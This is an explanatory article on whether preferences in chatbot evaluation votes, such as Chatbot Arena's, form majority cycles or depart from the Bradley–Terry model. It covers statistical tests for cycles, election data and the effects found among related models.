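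The theorem's other limit is that its transitivity condition treats a tie as a preference in both directions. If the split between A and C in this example were exactly 50–50, the population would count as intransitive and the theorem wouldn't apply. Samples would cycle about half the time, however large they were. No real population is exactly tied, but the models at the top of a leaderboard can be so close that there aren't enough votes to distinguish the split from a tie.

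### Many answers and few labelers

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues published a proof that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, which seems to suggest the opposite. They conclude from this that training methods based on reward models can't fully capture human preferences.

Their assumptions are specific. There are $n$ answers to one prompt and $m$ labelers (the people who judge them), with both numbers at least three. Each labeler has a strict ranking of all $n$ answers, without ties, and draws it independently of the other labelers from the same *Luce model*. This model gives each answer $i$ a positive weight $\lambda_i$. A labeler builds a ranking from the top down, each time choosing among the remaining answers with probabilities proportional to their weights. The weights may differ, but they must all lie between two fixed positive numbers, however many answers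 there are. Then

$$P(\text{at least one majority cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that depend on the number of labelers and on the two bounds. If all the weights are equal, the Luce model reduces to impartial culture, and the constants no longer depend on the number of labelers.

If three labelers rank 300 answers at random, and the answers are divided into 100 separate groups of three, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. The groups are independent, so the chance that none of them does is $(17/18)^{100}$, or about 0.3%. The chance of no cycle anywhere is even lower, because 300 answers contain millions of other groups of three. Unequal weights make each group less likely to cycle, but if the weights are bounded, each group's chance stays above some fixed positive number, so with enough groups a cycle is still almost certain.

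The theorem is about whether a cycle exists somewhere in a growing set of answers. It gives no useful estimate of how often a given group of three cycles. If three answers have weights 4, 2 and 1, three labelers produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, less than half the random rate. With many items, a cycle is also likely to exist somewhere even if cycles are very rare. The 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard form 12,884,725 groups of three, so if one group in a million cycled, there would be about 13 cycles.

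The theorem also doesn't imply that the cycles have large margins. With three labelers, every majority in a cycle of three is 2–1, so one more labeler could turn any of them into a tie.

The more serious problem is where the cycles come from. In a Luce model, the chance that a labeler prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores equal to the logarithms of the weights. The population in the theorem therefore has no cycles, and its win rates satisfy additivity exactly. Cycles appear only because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population. With weights 4, 2 and 1, raising the number of labelers from 3 to 101 cuts the chance of a cycle from 2.5% to less than 0.1%.

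The theorem therefore supports the conclusion about reward models only if "human preferences" means the majorities within one small panel. If it means what people in general prefer, then in the theorem's own setting a Bradley–Terry reward model is the right model, and the remedy for the cycles is more labelers. Reward models may well fail to capture preferences for other reasons, but the theorem doesn't show this.

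Liu and colleagues keep the number of labelers fixed while the number of answers grows. They argue that this suits chatbots, which can generate unlimited answers while developers can hire only so many people, but they acknowledge that labelers in practice usually rank only a few answers. They describe what happens when both numbers grow together as an open question. That case is probably more relevant to a developer who can afford more of both.

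They also prove that a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of answers, $n$, grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the chance that one exists falls as $n^{-1/2}$ with three labelers and $n^{-2/3}$ with five. This is true even if one answer is much better than the rest. Suppose one answer has weight 10 and 99 others have weight 1. A labeler prefers the good answer to a given rival 91% of the time, but a majority of three labelers prefers the rival about 2.3% of the time. With 99 rivals, an average of 2.3 of them beat the good answer. Here, a Condorcet winner is missing because the best answer faces many rivals that each have a small chance of beating it, rather than because people disagree about which answer is best.

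### How often cycles turn up in elections

Real voters produce far fewer cycles than random ones. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) counted how many elections in four collections of ranked ballots had a Condorcet winner. The last column below gives the impartial-culture figure for very many voters and the average number of options. It is only a rough guide, because the elections vary in size.

| Collection | Elections | Average options | Average voters | Had a Condorcet winner | Random ranking |
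|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 73.6% | 54.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.7% | 63.1% |
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.6% | 74.9% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% | 68.5% |

The averages for the online polls cover only those that had a winner. Of the Scottish elections, 1,056 had a Condorcet winner and 14 did not. Two of the American elections also lacked one.

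The online polls may be less of an exception than they look, because a poll can lack a Condorcet winner without having a cycle. Todd and Volić count a tied pair as a win for neither option, so a single tie can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner. Ties are common in small polls. With ten ballots, two evenly matched options tie about a quarter of the time. With two ballots, a cycle is impossible, but there is a Condorcet winner only if both voters put the same option first. Four voters who fully rank three options can't produce a cycle either, because the three majorities would need three votes each, or nine in all, and each voter can supply only two, or eight in all. The 26.4% of polls without a winner therefore reflect both ties and cycles, and the share with a cycle at the top could be much smaller.

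The two American elections without a Condorcet winner had cycles, and each cycle depended on a close result. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election with roughly 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, there would have been no cycle. Margins of this size are close to what chance alone would produce among 10,000 voters with no preference between the three, so the ballots can't show whether the wider public also had cyclic preferences.

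National elections have even fewer cycles. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, with an average of about 1,730 respondents each, and converts their 11-point ratings of parties or candidates into rankings. All 212 parliamentary elections and 40 of the 41 presidential elections had a Condorcet winner. The exception was Peru in 2011. If people had ranked at random, about 22 of the 253 elections would be expected to lack a winner even with only three parties each, and many had more than three, which raises the expected number.

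Barbaro and Kurella also checked how much their results depended on who happened to answer the surveys. They drew 10,000 new samples, with replacement, from each survey's respondents and looked for cycles in each sample. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the samples had a cycle at the top. About 26% of the samples from Peru's presidential election had one, but none did after they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also found four elections with a cycle below the Condorcet winner, which they would have missed if they had only counted elections without a Condorcet winner.

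Their data rely on two guesses about what respondents think: that they rank an unrated party last, and that equal ratings mean indifference. The results hardly changed, however, when missing ratings were filled in with the median or random noise was added to break ties. They report that, according to a 2014 survey of the literature, the question was far from settled, mainly for lack of reliable data, and that previous studies had found only two national elections with a likely cycle, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. Harrison-Trainor also lists reported cycles in the US House of Representatives and the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments, though List cites a critique by Gerry Mackie of some of the best-known examples.

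Most of these elections had thousands of voters choosing among a handful of options, and in those conditions a slight shared preference removes cycles. Barbaro and Kurella suggest that voters' opinions of parties also follow a few political divisions, perhaps only one, so their rankings are far from random. Votes on chatbots may lack both of these features. The online polls, with dozens of voters and about nine options, more closely resemble a panel of labelers judging answers to one prompt. Arena has far more votes, but it spreads them over many pairs, and votes between its leading models split almost evenly. Cycles among those models in the recorded votes would be unsurprising even if every voter, and the public as a whole, had a consistent ranking.

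## How to test for cycles in a sample of votes

A cycle in recorded votes can arise by chance from who happened to vote, especially among closely matched models. In the earlier example, 51% of the population prefers A to B, 51% prefers B to C, and 52% prefers A to C. A sample of 1,001 votes on each pair has a 12% chance of forming a cycle. About half of these false cycles occur because C beats A by luck while the other two results are correct, and the rest occur because B beats A and C beats B by luck. The strength of the evidence from an observed cycle therefore depends on how large its majorities are for the number of votes behind them.

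### Confirming one named cycle

Suppose someone claims, before the votes come in, that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. You can test each of the three majorities separately, using only the decisive votes between those two models. If A and B were equally good, A would get 527 or more out of 1,000 votes slightly less than 5% of the time, so A needs at least 527 to pass at the 5% level. The cycle passes if all three majorities do.

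Running three tests doesn't require a stricter threshold. If the cycle isn't real, at least one of its majorities is false, and that one has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all three pass is also at most 5%. If all three pairs are exactly tied, the named cycle has a 0.05³ chance of passing, or 1 in 8,000.

The price is that a real cycle often fails. For an 80% chance that all three majorities pass, each needs a 92.8% chance, since 0.928³ is about 0.8. (This assumes that different people vote on each pair, so that the three results are independent.) If every majority in the cycle has a true win rate of $p$, the number of decisive votes needed on each pair is

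$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 1.463)^2}{4\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2}$$

A one-sided 5% test requires the observed win rate to exceed 50% by 1.645 standard errors. To pass 92.8% of the time, the true win rate must exceed 50% by another 1.463 standard errors, or 3.108 in total. With $n$ votes per pair, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, so majorities of 52% require about 6,000 votes per pair, or 18,000 for a three-model cycle.

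| True majority in each pair | Decisive votes needed per pair |
|---|---|
| 51% | 24,000 |
| 52% | 6,000 |
| 53% | 2,700 |
| 55% | 1,000 |
| 60% | 240 |
| 65% | 100 |

If the majorities are unequal, the number of votes needed depends mostly on the smallest one. Detecting a cycle with one majority of 52% and two very large ones still takes about 3,900 votes on the pair with the 52% majority.

Arena's nine million text votes average about a hundred per pair of models, which is enough to confirm a cycle only if its majorities are around 65%. Three majorities of 65% add up to 195%, and the total can't exceed 200% if each voter is consistent, so these are nearly the most lopsided cycles possible. Cycles with smaller majorities could realistically be found only among pairs that Arena sampled much more often than average.

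### Searching through many possible cycles

In practice, analysts search every group of three models and report the ones that cycle, rather than choosing a cycle to test in advance. With 129 models, there are 349,504 such groups. If voters had no preferences at all, about 87,000 of these would show a cycle in the votes, and about 87 would pass all three tests at the 5% level. Chance alone could therefore produce a list of several dozen "significant" cycles.

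The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of groups. Each majority then has to be significant at a level of about 1 in 7 million, and detecting a cycle of 52% majorities takes about 27,000 votes per pair instead of 6,000.

Correcting for the number of pairs instead takes fewer votes, and it is enough because a cycle is made up of pair results. The 129 models form 8,256 pairs. If every majority has to pass a two-sided test at 0.05/8,256, the chance of even one false majority is at most 5%. So, with at least 95% confidence, every cycle among the majorities that pass is real, however many cycles the analyst checks. For a majority of 52%, this takes about 22,000 votes per pair. Restricting the search to ten models, chosen for a reason other than their results against each other, reduces this to about 14,000.

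The analyst can also search the old votes for a candidate cycle and test it on new ones. Testing one candidate takes only the original figure of 6,000 new votes per pair. The old votes will probably overstate the cycle's margins, since the search picked out the cycles that looked strongest. If the old votes show a 55% majority, the true majority may be only 52%, and a new sample planned around 55% would then be too small.

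One approach is to count the cycles in the sample without claiming that any particular one is real. Singh and Davidov trace this approach to Kendall and Smith, who in 1940 defined a coefficient of consistency based on the number of three-way cycles. Among closely matched models, most of these cycles are noise, so the count needs a baseline from simulated votes, as do the global tests below.

### The likelihood-ratio test

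Pooling the evidence from all pairs is more sensitive than testing them separately. The standard way to do this is to test whether the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model. The likelihood-ratio test compares two descriptions of the same votes. One is the best-fitting set of Bradley–Terry scores, and the other gives every pair its own win rate, equal to the one in the votes. The second always fits at least as well, and the test measures by how much:

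$$G^2 = 2\sum_{i \ne j} w_{ij} \ln \frac{w_{ij}}{\hat{w}_{ij}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of votes for $i$ over $j$, and $\hat{w}_{ij}$ is the number that the fitted scores predict. If the Bradley–Terry model is true and each pair has plenty of votes, $G^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of independent loops among the compared pairs, which is the number of pairs minus the number of models, plus one.

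Suppose each pair in the earlier example has 100 votes, so that A beats B with 60%, B beats C with 60% and A beats C with 52%. The fitted scores predict each pair's result to within about six votes, and $G^2$ is 4.4. Three models form one loop, so the test has one degree of freedom, and if Bradley–Terry holds, $G^2$ exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. The test therefore rejects Bradley–Terry, although the votes contain no cycle.

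With 10,000 votes on each pair and the same percentages, $G^2$ is 436, which is overwhelming evidence against Bradley–Terry. But those votes also show beyond reasonable doubt that A beats C, which rules out a cycle. So even very strong evidence against additivity doesn't establish a cycle.

The test is still useful because it needs fewer votes. For a true cycle of three 52% majorities, about 1,600 votes per pair give an 80% chance of rejecting Bradley–Terry, compared with 6,000 to confirm the cycle. Fewer votes are enough because the test supports only the weaker conclusion that no set of Bradley–Terry scores produces these win rates.

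In principle, a global test could check for cycles directly. For every ranking of the models, it would find the win rates that fit the votes best without contradicting that ranking, and it would reject the hypothesis of no cycles if even the best ranking fits badly. If three models form a cycle in the votes, the best ranking contradicts only the smallest majority, so the test checks whether that majority could be due to chance. With many models, the search becomes hard. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) notes that finding the ranking closest to the voters' preferences is computationally intractable in general, and offers a method that needs only least squares.

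### HodgeRank and the cyclic share

Their method, known as HodgeRank, makes the same split that defines the cyclic share, but it also allows for pairs with unequal numbers of votes. For votes on chatbots it works as follows. Take the log-odds $\ell_{ij}$ for each pair. (A model that won every vote against another would have infinite log-odds, so Xing first adds half a vote to each side.) Then find the scores $s$ whose differences come closest to the log-odds, giving each pair a weight equal to its number of votes $n_{ij}$. What is left over for each pair is the remainder $r_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - (s_i - s_j)$, and the cyclic share is

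$$\frac{\sum n_{ij}\, r_{ij}^2}{\sum n_{ij}\, \ell_{ij}^2}$$

with both sums running over the compared pairs. When every pair has the same number of votes, this is the cyclic share defined earlier.

Jiang and colleagues call the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If the remainder is small, they expect the ranking to reflect a majority consensus, and if it is large, no reasonable ranking exists. This fairly describes the list as a whole, but a cycle can still exist when the remainder is small, as in the earlier example with a cyclic share of 0.03%.

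They also split the remainder into loops of three and longer loops that no combination of threes can account for. In their example, a panel of gourmets can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The inconsistency here is local, so the ranking is reliable for items far apart but not for neighbours. A leaderboard might well look like this, with clear gaps between generations of models and no stable order within a generation.

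Xing proves that, for win rates near 50%, the information that the best scores lose per vote is one-eighth of the average squared remainder. $G^2$ is therefore roughly a quarter of $\sum n_{ij} r_{ij}^2$. In the example with 100 votes per pair, this gives 4.5, while the exact value is 4.4. As votes come in, $G^2$ keeps growing but the cyclic share settles to a fixed value, so the share is the better measure of how large the misfit is.

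### How much cyclic share noise produces

The cyclic share is never zero in real votes, because sampling error alone adds some cyclic variation to the log-odds. If voters had no preferences among three models and each pair had the same number of votes, the expected share would be one-third. With ten such models it would be 80%, because ten scores can account for only a small part of the possible variation in 45 win rates. Adding some much weaker models would reduce the share to a few per cent, even if nothing changed among the original ten. A figure such as 5% can therefore be interpreted only against a baseline for the same models and the same number of votes.

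Xing obtains the baseline with a *parametric bootstrap*, which simulates votes from a world where Bradley–Terry is true:

1. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to the real votes.
2. For every pair, draw as many simulated votes as people really cast, using the win rate that the scores predict.
3. Compute the cyclic share of the simulated votes.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and count how often the simulated share is at least as large as the real one.

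If that happens in fewer than 5% of the simulations, the test rejects Bradley–Terry at the 5% level. The same simulations can supply the baseline for $G^2$, which is useful when many pairs have few votes and the chi-squared approximation is poor. On Arena votes, Xing found a share of 4.2%, compared with the 2.5% that noise alone would produce on average, and both tests rejected Bradley–Terry.

A rejection here, like one from the likelihood-ratio test, doesn't show which models are responsible. Weak evidence from many pairs can add up to strong evidence overall even when no group of three models stands out, as Xing reports. The largest deviation around any triangle was about three standard errors, and chance produces one that large in about one triangle in 370.

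### What any test of Bradley–Terry can detect

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, work out how far from Bradley–Terry the true win rates must be before a test can reliably notice. They consider $n$ models with $k$ votes on each pair. Their measure of distance is essentially the typical gap, averaged over all pairs, between the true win rates and those of the closest Bradley–Terry model. The critical distance is the smallest at which some test can keep its false-alarm rate and its miss rate, added together and each taken in the worst case, below one-half. They prove that, when people have compared every pair, this distance is proportional to

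$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}$$

They prove that their test succeeds at some constant multiple of this distance and that no test can succeed below some smaller multiple.

With 100 votes per pair, the sampling error for a single pair is around $1/\sqrt{100}$, or ten percentage points, while the critical distance for 100 models is on the order of one point. Adding models shrinks the critical distance even if the votes per pair stay fixed, because each new model brings only one new score to fit but many new pairs to check it against.

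This sensitivity applies to misfit that is spread across the whole table. Suppose that, among the same 100 models, three pairs deviate from Bradley–Terry by ten points each. The root-mean-square deviation over all 4,950 pairs is then about a quarter of a point, which is probably too small for a global test to detect, and it shrinks further as more models are added. A global test is therefore good at detecting a slight misfit everywhere and poor at detecting one isolated cycle among many models that otherwise fit. The test of a named cycle has the opposite strengths.

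The test relies on a different way of describing Bradley–Terry, as a random walk over the models. At each step, the walker picks an opponent of its current model at random and moves to that opponent if it wins the next vote. Over time, the walker spends more time on stronger models. If Bradley–Terry is true, it moves from A to B as often as from B to A, for every pair. If there is a loop, the walker tends to circulate around it, so it moves more often in one direction than the other. Makur and Singh's statistic estimates the squared difference between the two frequencies, summed over all pairs.

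Their theory doesn't give the exact cut-off for a particular dataset, so they propose two ways to find it. One is to simulate many Bradley–Terry models with random scores and take the value that 95% of the simulations stay below. The other uses only the real votes. It follows votes from loser to winner until it returns to the starting model, reverses every vote in that loop, and repeats this many times. Under Bradley–Terry the two directions of a loop are equally likely, so the shuffled votes are as plausible as the real ones. The two cut-offs agreed closely in their simulations.

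Their sports results show how data can fail the test without any cycle. One-day cricket matches between eight national teams, from 1999 to 2017, failed over most periods, and Makur and Singh attribute this partly to home advantage. American football results fitted well over a few seasons but failed over longer periods, probably because the teams changed. Votes on chatbots have similar problems, such as voters who favour the answer on the left and a mix of prompts that shifts from month to month.

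### Finding which loops are responsible

After a rejection, the next step is to find which AI models cause it. Singh and Davidov treat this as a problem of choosing a statistical model. They start with a list of every group of three AI models as a possible loop, then add loops to the scores until the remaining misfit looks like noise.

The loops overlap, so different sets of loops can produce the same win rates. With four models, a loop through B, C and D has exactly the same effect as three loops combined: one through A, B and C, one through A, C and D, and the reverse of one through A, B and D. The votes fit both explanations equally well, so Singh and Davidov look for the one with the fewest loops. They prove that their procedure finds the right loops under suitable conditions and with enough data. They acknowledge, however, that their assumption that few loops generated the data generally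 can't be tested directly.

The assumption seems reasonable if a few models have unusual strengths, but less so if every pair misfits slightly, as might happen when voters differ in many small ways. Singh and Davidov develop the method mainly for real-valued outcomes, such as points margins, and only discuss how to extend it to votes. A loop that the method selects departs from additivity but may not be a majority cycle, so an analyst would still have to apply the test of three majorities to those three models.

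### Ties, uneven sampling and repeat voters

The calculations so far assume independent decisive votes on pairs chosen without regard to the results. Real votes depart from this in several ways.

**Ties.** Tests of majorities can ignore ties, but ties increase the number of battles needed. If 31% of battles are ties, as in Xing's data, it takes about 8,700 battles to get 6,000 decisive votes. Counting a tie as half a win for each side doesn't change either side's lead, but it can weaken the test if a simulation treats ties as ordinary votes, because the simulation then gives them the randomness of coin tosses. With 31% ties, this reduces the lead, measured in standard errors, by about 17%. This may be part of why Xing's evidence against Bradley–Terry fell short of significance when ties counted as half-wins.

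Counting votes twice can lead to the opposite mistake of rejecting a model that fits. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Arena's calculation counts every win twice and every tie as one win for each side. This doesn't affect the scores, but using the doubled counts in a likelihood-ratio test would double $G^2$.

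**Adaptive choice of pairs.** Makur and Singh require that the set of compared pairs doesn't depend on how the votes turned out. Leaderboards often break this rule because a platform learns more from some match-ups than from others. The clearest danger is stopping early. If an analyst runs a 5% two-sided test after every tenth of the votes and stops at the first significant result, the analyst will find a false majority between two tied models about 19% of the time.

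Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation*, distinguish two kinds of adaptive sampling. One chooses the next pair based only on which pairs people have already compared, and the other also uses how they voted. Sampling that ignores the outcomes is safe for these tests, because each pair would have received the same number of votes whatever people preferred. If the sampling does use the outcomes, a simulation that holds those numbers fixed, as Xing's does, isn't quite right. A better simulation would apply the platform's sampling rule as it generates votes, which requires the platform to publish that rule.

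**Sparse comparisons.** Makur and Singh's guarantees require that every model have roughly the same number of opponents and that no group of models be nearly cut off from the rest. The paper shows that a random choice of pairs meets both conditions even with few pairs, as long as the average number of opponents per model is at least some multiple of the logarithm of the number of models. Arena's pairs are not chosen at random, because they depend on which models were on the site at the same time.

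Analysts also make the table sparser by discarding pairs with few votes. A high cut-off removes noisy win rates, but it also removes loops that could reveal a misfit. Xing kept pairs with at least 100 decisive votes and checked that cut-offs of 50 and 200 also led to rejection. Gaps in the table create the long loops in Jiang and colleagues' split. Xu and colleagues warn that these loops are the most troublesome, because removing the right comparisons can make almost any model rank first.

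**Repeat voters.** Several votes from one person carry less information than the same number from different people. If each voter casts $m$ votes on a pair, and two votes from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of votes is the actual number divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Suppose 143 people, the size of the group behind Anthropic's HH dataset, cast 6,000 votes on one pair of models, or 42 each. With a correlation of 0.05, those votes are equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones, a third of the number needed to detect a 52% cycle. The problem is probably much smaller on Arena, where the average voter in early 2024 had cast fewer than three votes across all pairs, unless a few people vote very often.

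A bootstrap that draws each vote independently ignores the correlation between votes from the same voter, so it underestimates the noise. Resampling whole voters gives more accurate margins of error, but it requires a stable identifier for each voter. With identifiers, an analyst can also use Xu and colleagues' version of HodgeRank, which keeps each voter's choices separate and includes a term for the tendency to favour one position on the screen.

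### How a few votes can change a rank

A separate worry is that a leaderboard's top places may depend on a handful of votes. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the order. There are too many sets to try them all, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores, dropped the most influential votes, and refit the scores to confirm that the order changed.

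In a published set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, dropping two was enough to change the top model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. That is 0.0035% of the votes, though the paper's abstract says 0.003%. Dropping three changed the top five. One passage in the paper gives the two models' original order the other way round, but both dropped votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, so removing them can only have moved it up. On the same dataset, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, had to drop five votes or reverse three to change the top model. The two results don't conflict, because neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest set.

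These are worst cases. When Huang and colleagues dropped a random 1% of the votes, about 575 of them, the top model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. With ranks based on confidence intervals, which treat models with overlapping intervals as tied, removing 29 votes, only 0.05%, was enough to change which models ranked first. On MT-bench, a smaller test with 80 prepared questions and expert judges, changing the top rank took removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the careful questions made its ranking more stable, but MT-bench also had only six models, which may have been further apart.

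The two influential votes were losses to Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Bradley–Terry predicts that a leading model will nearly always beat such opponents, so losing to one lowers its score far more than losing to a close rival. Neither vote was between the two leaders, so the votes changed the order of their scores without changing the majority in their direct contest.

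The majority relation doesn't have this weakness, since only votes on a pair can change the result for that pair. To break a cycle by deleting votes, someone would have to erase its smallest lead. If that lead comes from a 52% majority of 6,000 votes, it is 240 votes, or 4% of the votes on the pair. If it comes from a majority of 51 votes to 49, deleting two votes is enough.

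## What Chatbot Arena votes show

Arena's text votes depart from the Bradley–Terry model by a small amount, but by more than chance can explain. Some tables of Arena win rates also contain majority cycles, but the reports of those cycles don't include a test of whether chance could have produced them. The evidence against the Bradley–Terry model is therefore much stronger than the evidence for cycles.

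### A small sample that fails Bradley–Terry

Xing used 57,477 battles among 64 models, the same data in which Huang and colleagues changed the top model by dropping two votes. Removing ties left nearly 40,000 decisive votes. Xing then kept only the pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and from these kept the largest group of models connected by such pairs. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 decisive votes. About 85% of the 496 possible pairs are missing, but the remaining 74 still contain 43 independent loops to check for majority cycles.

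The cyclic share in these votes is 4.2%. In simulations with noise alone, the share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in 5% of runs. The bootstrap p-value is 0.008, and the likelihood-ratio test gives a similar p-value of 0.007 ($G^2$ = 70.6 on 43 degrees of freedom).

The misfit is real but small. The best scores lose about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or roughly 0.0013 bits after Xing subtracts the part that noise would cause. For two evenly matched models, a loss of 0.0013 bits means the true win rate is about two percentage points from the predicted one, such as 52% instead of 50%.

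The p-value is 0.046 with a cut-off of 50 votes per pair and 0.008 with a cut-off of 200. When ties count as half wins, it rises to 0.06 on the same models and pairs, and the evidence disappears if pairs with few decisive votes can also meet the cut-off. Xing suggests that many uninformative votes dilute the signal.

No single triangle stands out. Xing notes, without attaching significance to it, that the triangles with the largest deviations involve closely related versions, such as gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-1106-preview alongside claude-2.1. This sample was unlikely to establish a cycle, because its pairs average 203 decisive votes, which is enough to confirm a named cycle only if the majorities are around 61%.

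### Close relatives in the full log

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) had about 31 times as many battles. It used Arena's public log of 1,799,991 anonymous votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs, an average of about 430 per pair, although some pairs have far more.

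Instead of searching for loops, they picked in advance a place where Bradley–Terry might fail, namely comparisons between close relatives. Before using any votes, they sorted the pairs by public model names and documentation:

- *Versions* are releases of one model at different dates or in different modes, such as gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613.
- *Sizes* are models of one generation from one lab, such as the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.
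- *Same-lab* pairs come from one lab but different generations.
- All other pairs are unrelated.

They then fitted Bradley–Terry with a multiplier on the score difference:

$$\ell_{ij} = k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)$$

The multiplier $k_{ij}$ is 1 for unrelated pairs and has a separate value for each kind of related pair. A multiplier above 1 means that votes between related models are more lopsided than their scores imply. The table gives the results for pairs with at least 50 decisive votes, along with a repeat of the analysis on newer votes from April to July 2025.

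| Relation | Pairs in the 2024 log | Multiplier, 2024 log (95% interval) | Multiplier, 2025 votes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.23 (0.97 to 2.37) |
| Sizes | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.21 (1.01 to 1.45) |
| Same lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.34) |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but their results against other models imply a win rate of 60.3%. The 4.4-point gap is about eight times the sampling error of the direct win rate.

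The likelihood-ratio statistic for the three multipliers together is 177.6 on three degrees of freedom. Because the votes vary more than independent coin tosses would, Bakshi and colleagues scale the statistic down to 104, which still gives a p-value below $10^{-21}$.

They also checked the effect without fitting any scores. For each pair with at least three shared opponents, they compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by both models' results against those opponents. The two figures come from separate votes. Under Bradley–Terry, a line through the points should have a slope of 1 when the figures are plotted against each other. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated pairs, 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for same-lab pairs.

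### The 2025 votes

The newer set has 135,634 votes on 53 models. It has about a thirteenth as many usable votes, so its intervals are wide, and two of the three in the table include 1. The evidence for a replication comes from the three multipliers taken together. With a cut-off of 30 decisive votes, which keeps 981 pairs, they jointly differ from 1 with a p-value of 0.004, or 0.008 after the same adjustment for extra variation.

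Bakshi and colleagues found no sign that the multipliers changed between the two sets. Pooling the sets gives multipliers of 1.35 for versions, 1.25 for sizes and 1.12 for same-lab pairs. The researchers acknowledge that the newer set is too small to show that the effect is equally strong in both. The order of the three multipliers is also less clear in the 2025 data, where they are nearly equal.

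A separate calculation suggests the effect may be smaller than the main figures imply. The joint fit uses votes between related models to help set the scores, which tends to overstate the multiplier a little. When the scores come only from votes between unrelated models, the best single multiplier for all relatives is 1.11 in the 2025 votes, compared with 1.16 in the joint fit. For models that were new in the last part of the 2024 log, it is 1.10, compared with 1.12. Resampling whole labs gives an interval of 0.89 to 1.28 for the 2025 votes, so this version of the test doesn't settle whether the effect carried over.

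### Checks on the family effect

Voters called a tie in 44% of battles between versions and 43% between sizes, but in only 35% between unrelated models. Among battles with a winner, related models also had larger winning margins than unrelated ones. The apparent size of the version effect depends most on how the analyst treats ties, as this selection of the checks shows.

| Analysis of the 2024 log | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
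|---|---|---|---|
| Main result, without ties | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties as a third outcome with its own probability | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Only pairs with at least 200 decisive votes | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| A new score for every model each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Without each model's first four weeks | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Coding prompts only | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
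| Same mix of prompts as unrelated pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

The half-win row is the most relevant to Arena, which has traditionally counted a tie as half a win for each model. Counting ties this way brings all three multipliers closer to 1, much as it weakened Xing's result. Leaving out "both are bad" votes and counting only plain ties as a third outcome gives a version multiplier of 1.43, so the low figure of 1.21 comes partly from battles in which the voter disliked both answers.

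Arena shows a new model often after its launch, frequently against its predecessor. If relatives met mainly in one period and played their other opponents in another, changes in the models or the voters could produce a false family effect. Giving every model a new score each week to account for this barely changes the multipliers. Bakshi and colleagues also looked at 387 unrelated pairs in which both models arrived within 14 days of each other, and found a multiplier of 0.99 for those pairs.

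Dropping any one family of models leaves the version multiplier between 1.34 and 1.43, and dropping pairs whose classification was a judgment call raises it to 1.44. The prompts are harder to rule out as an explanation, since related models may be strong on the same kinds of question. The newer vote sets include the prompts, so the team sorted these into 20 topics and gave every model a separate adjustment for each topic. The 2025 multipliers rose to 1.46, 1.20 and 1.24. But each topic still contains many different questions, and Arena has one vote on each pair of answers, so differences between individual prompts could still contribute.

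The sample of families is also small, with the 17 version pairs coming from 12 families and the 49 size pairs from 21. The pattern is credible for Arena in this period, but the 1.37 figure may not hold for future models.

### Why the family effect creates no cycles

The multipliers contradict additivity but can't produce a majority cycle. Multiplying a score difference by a positive number changes the size of a lead but not which model is ahead, so the formula always predicts that most voters prefer the model with the higher score.

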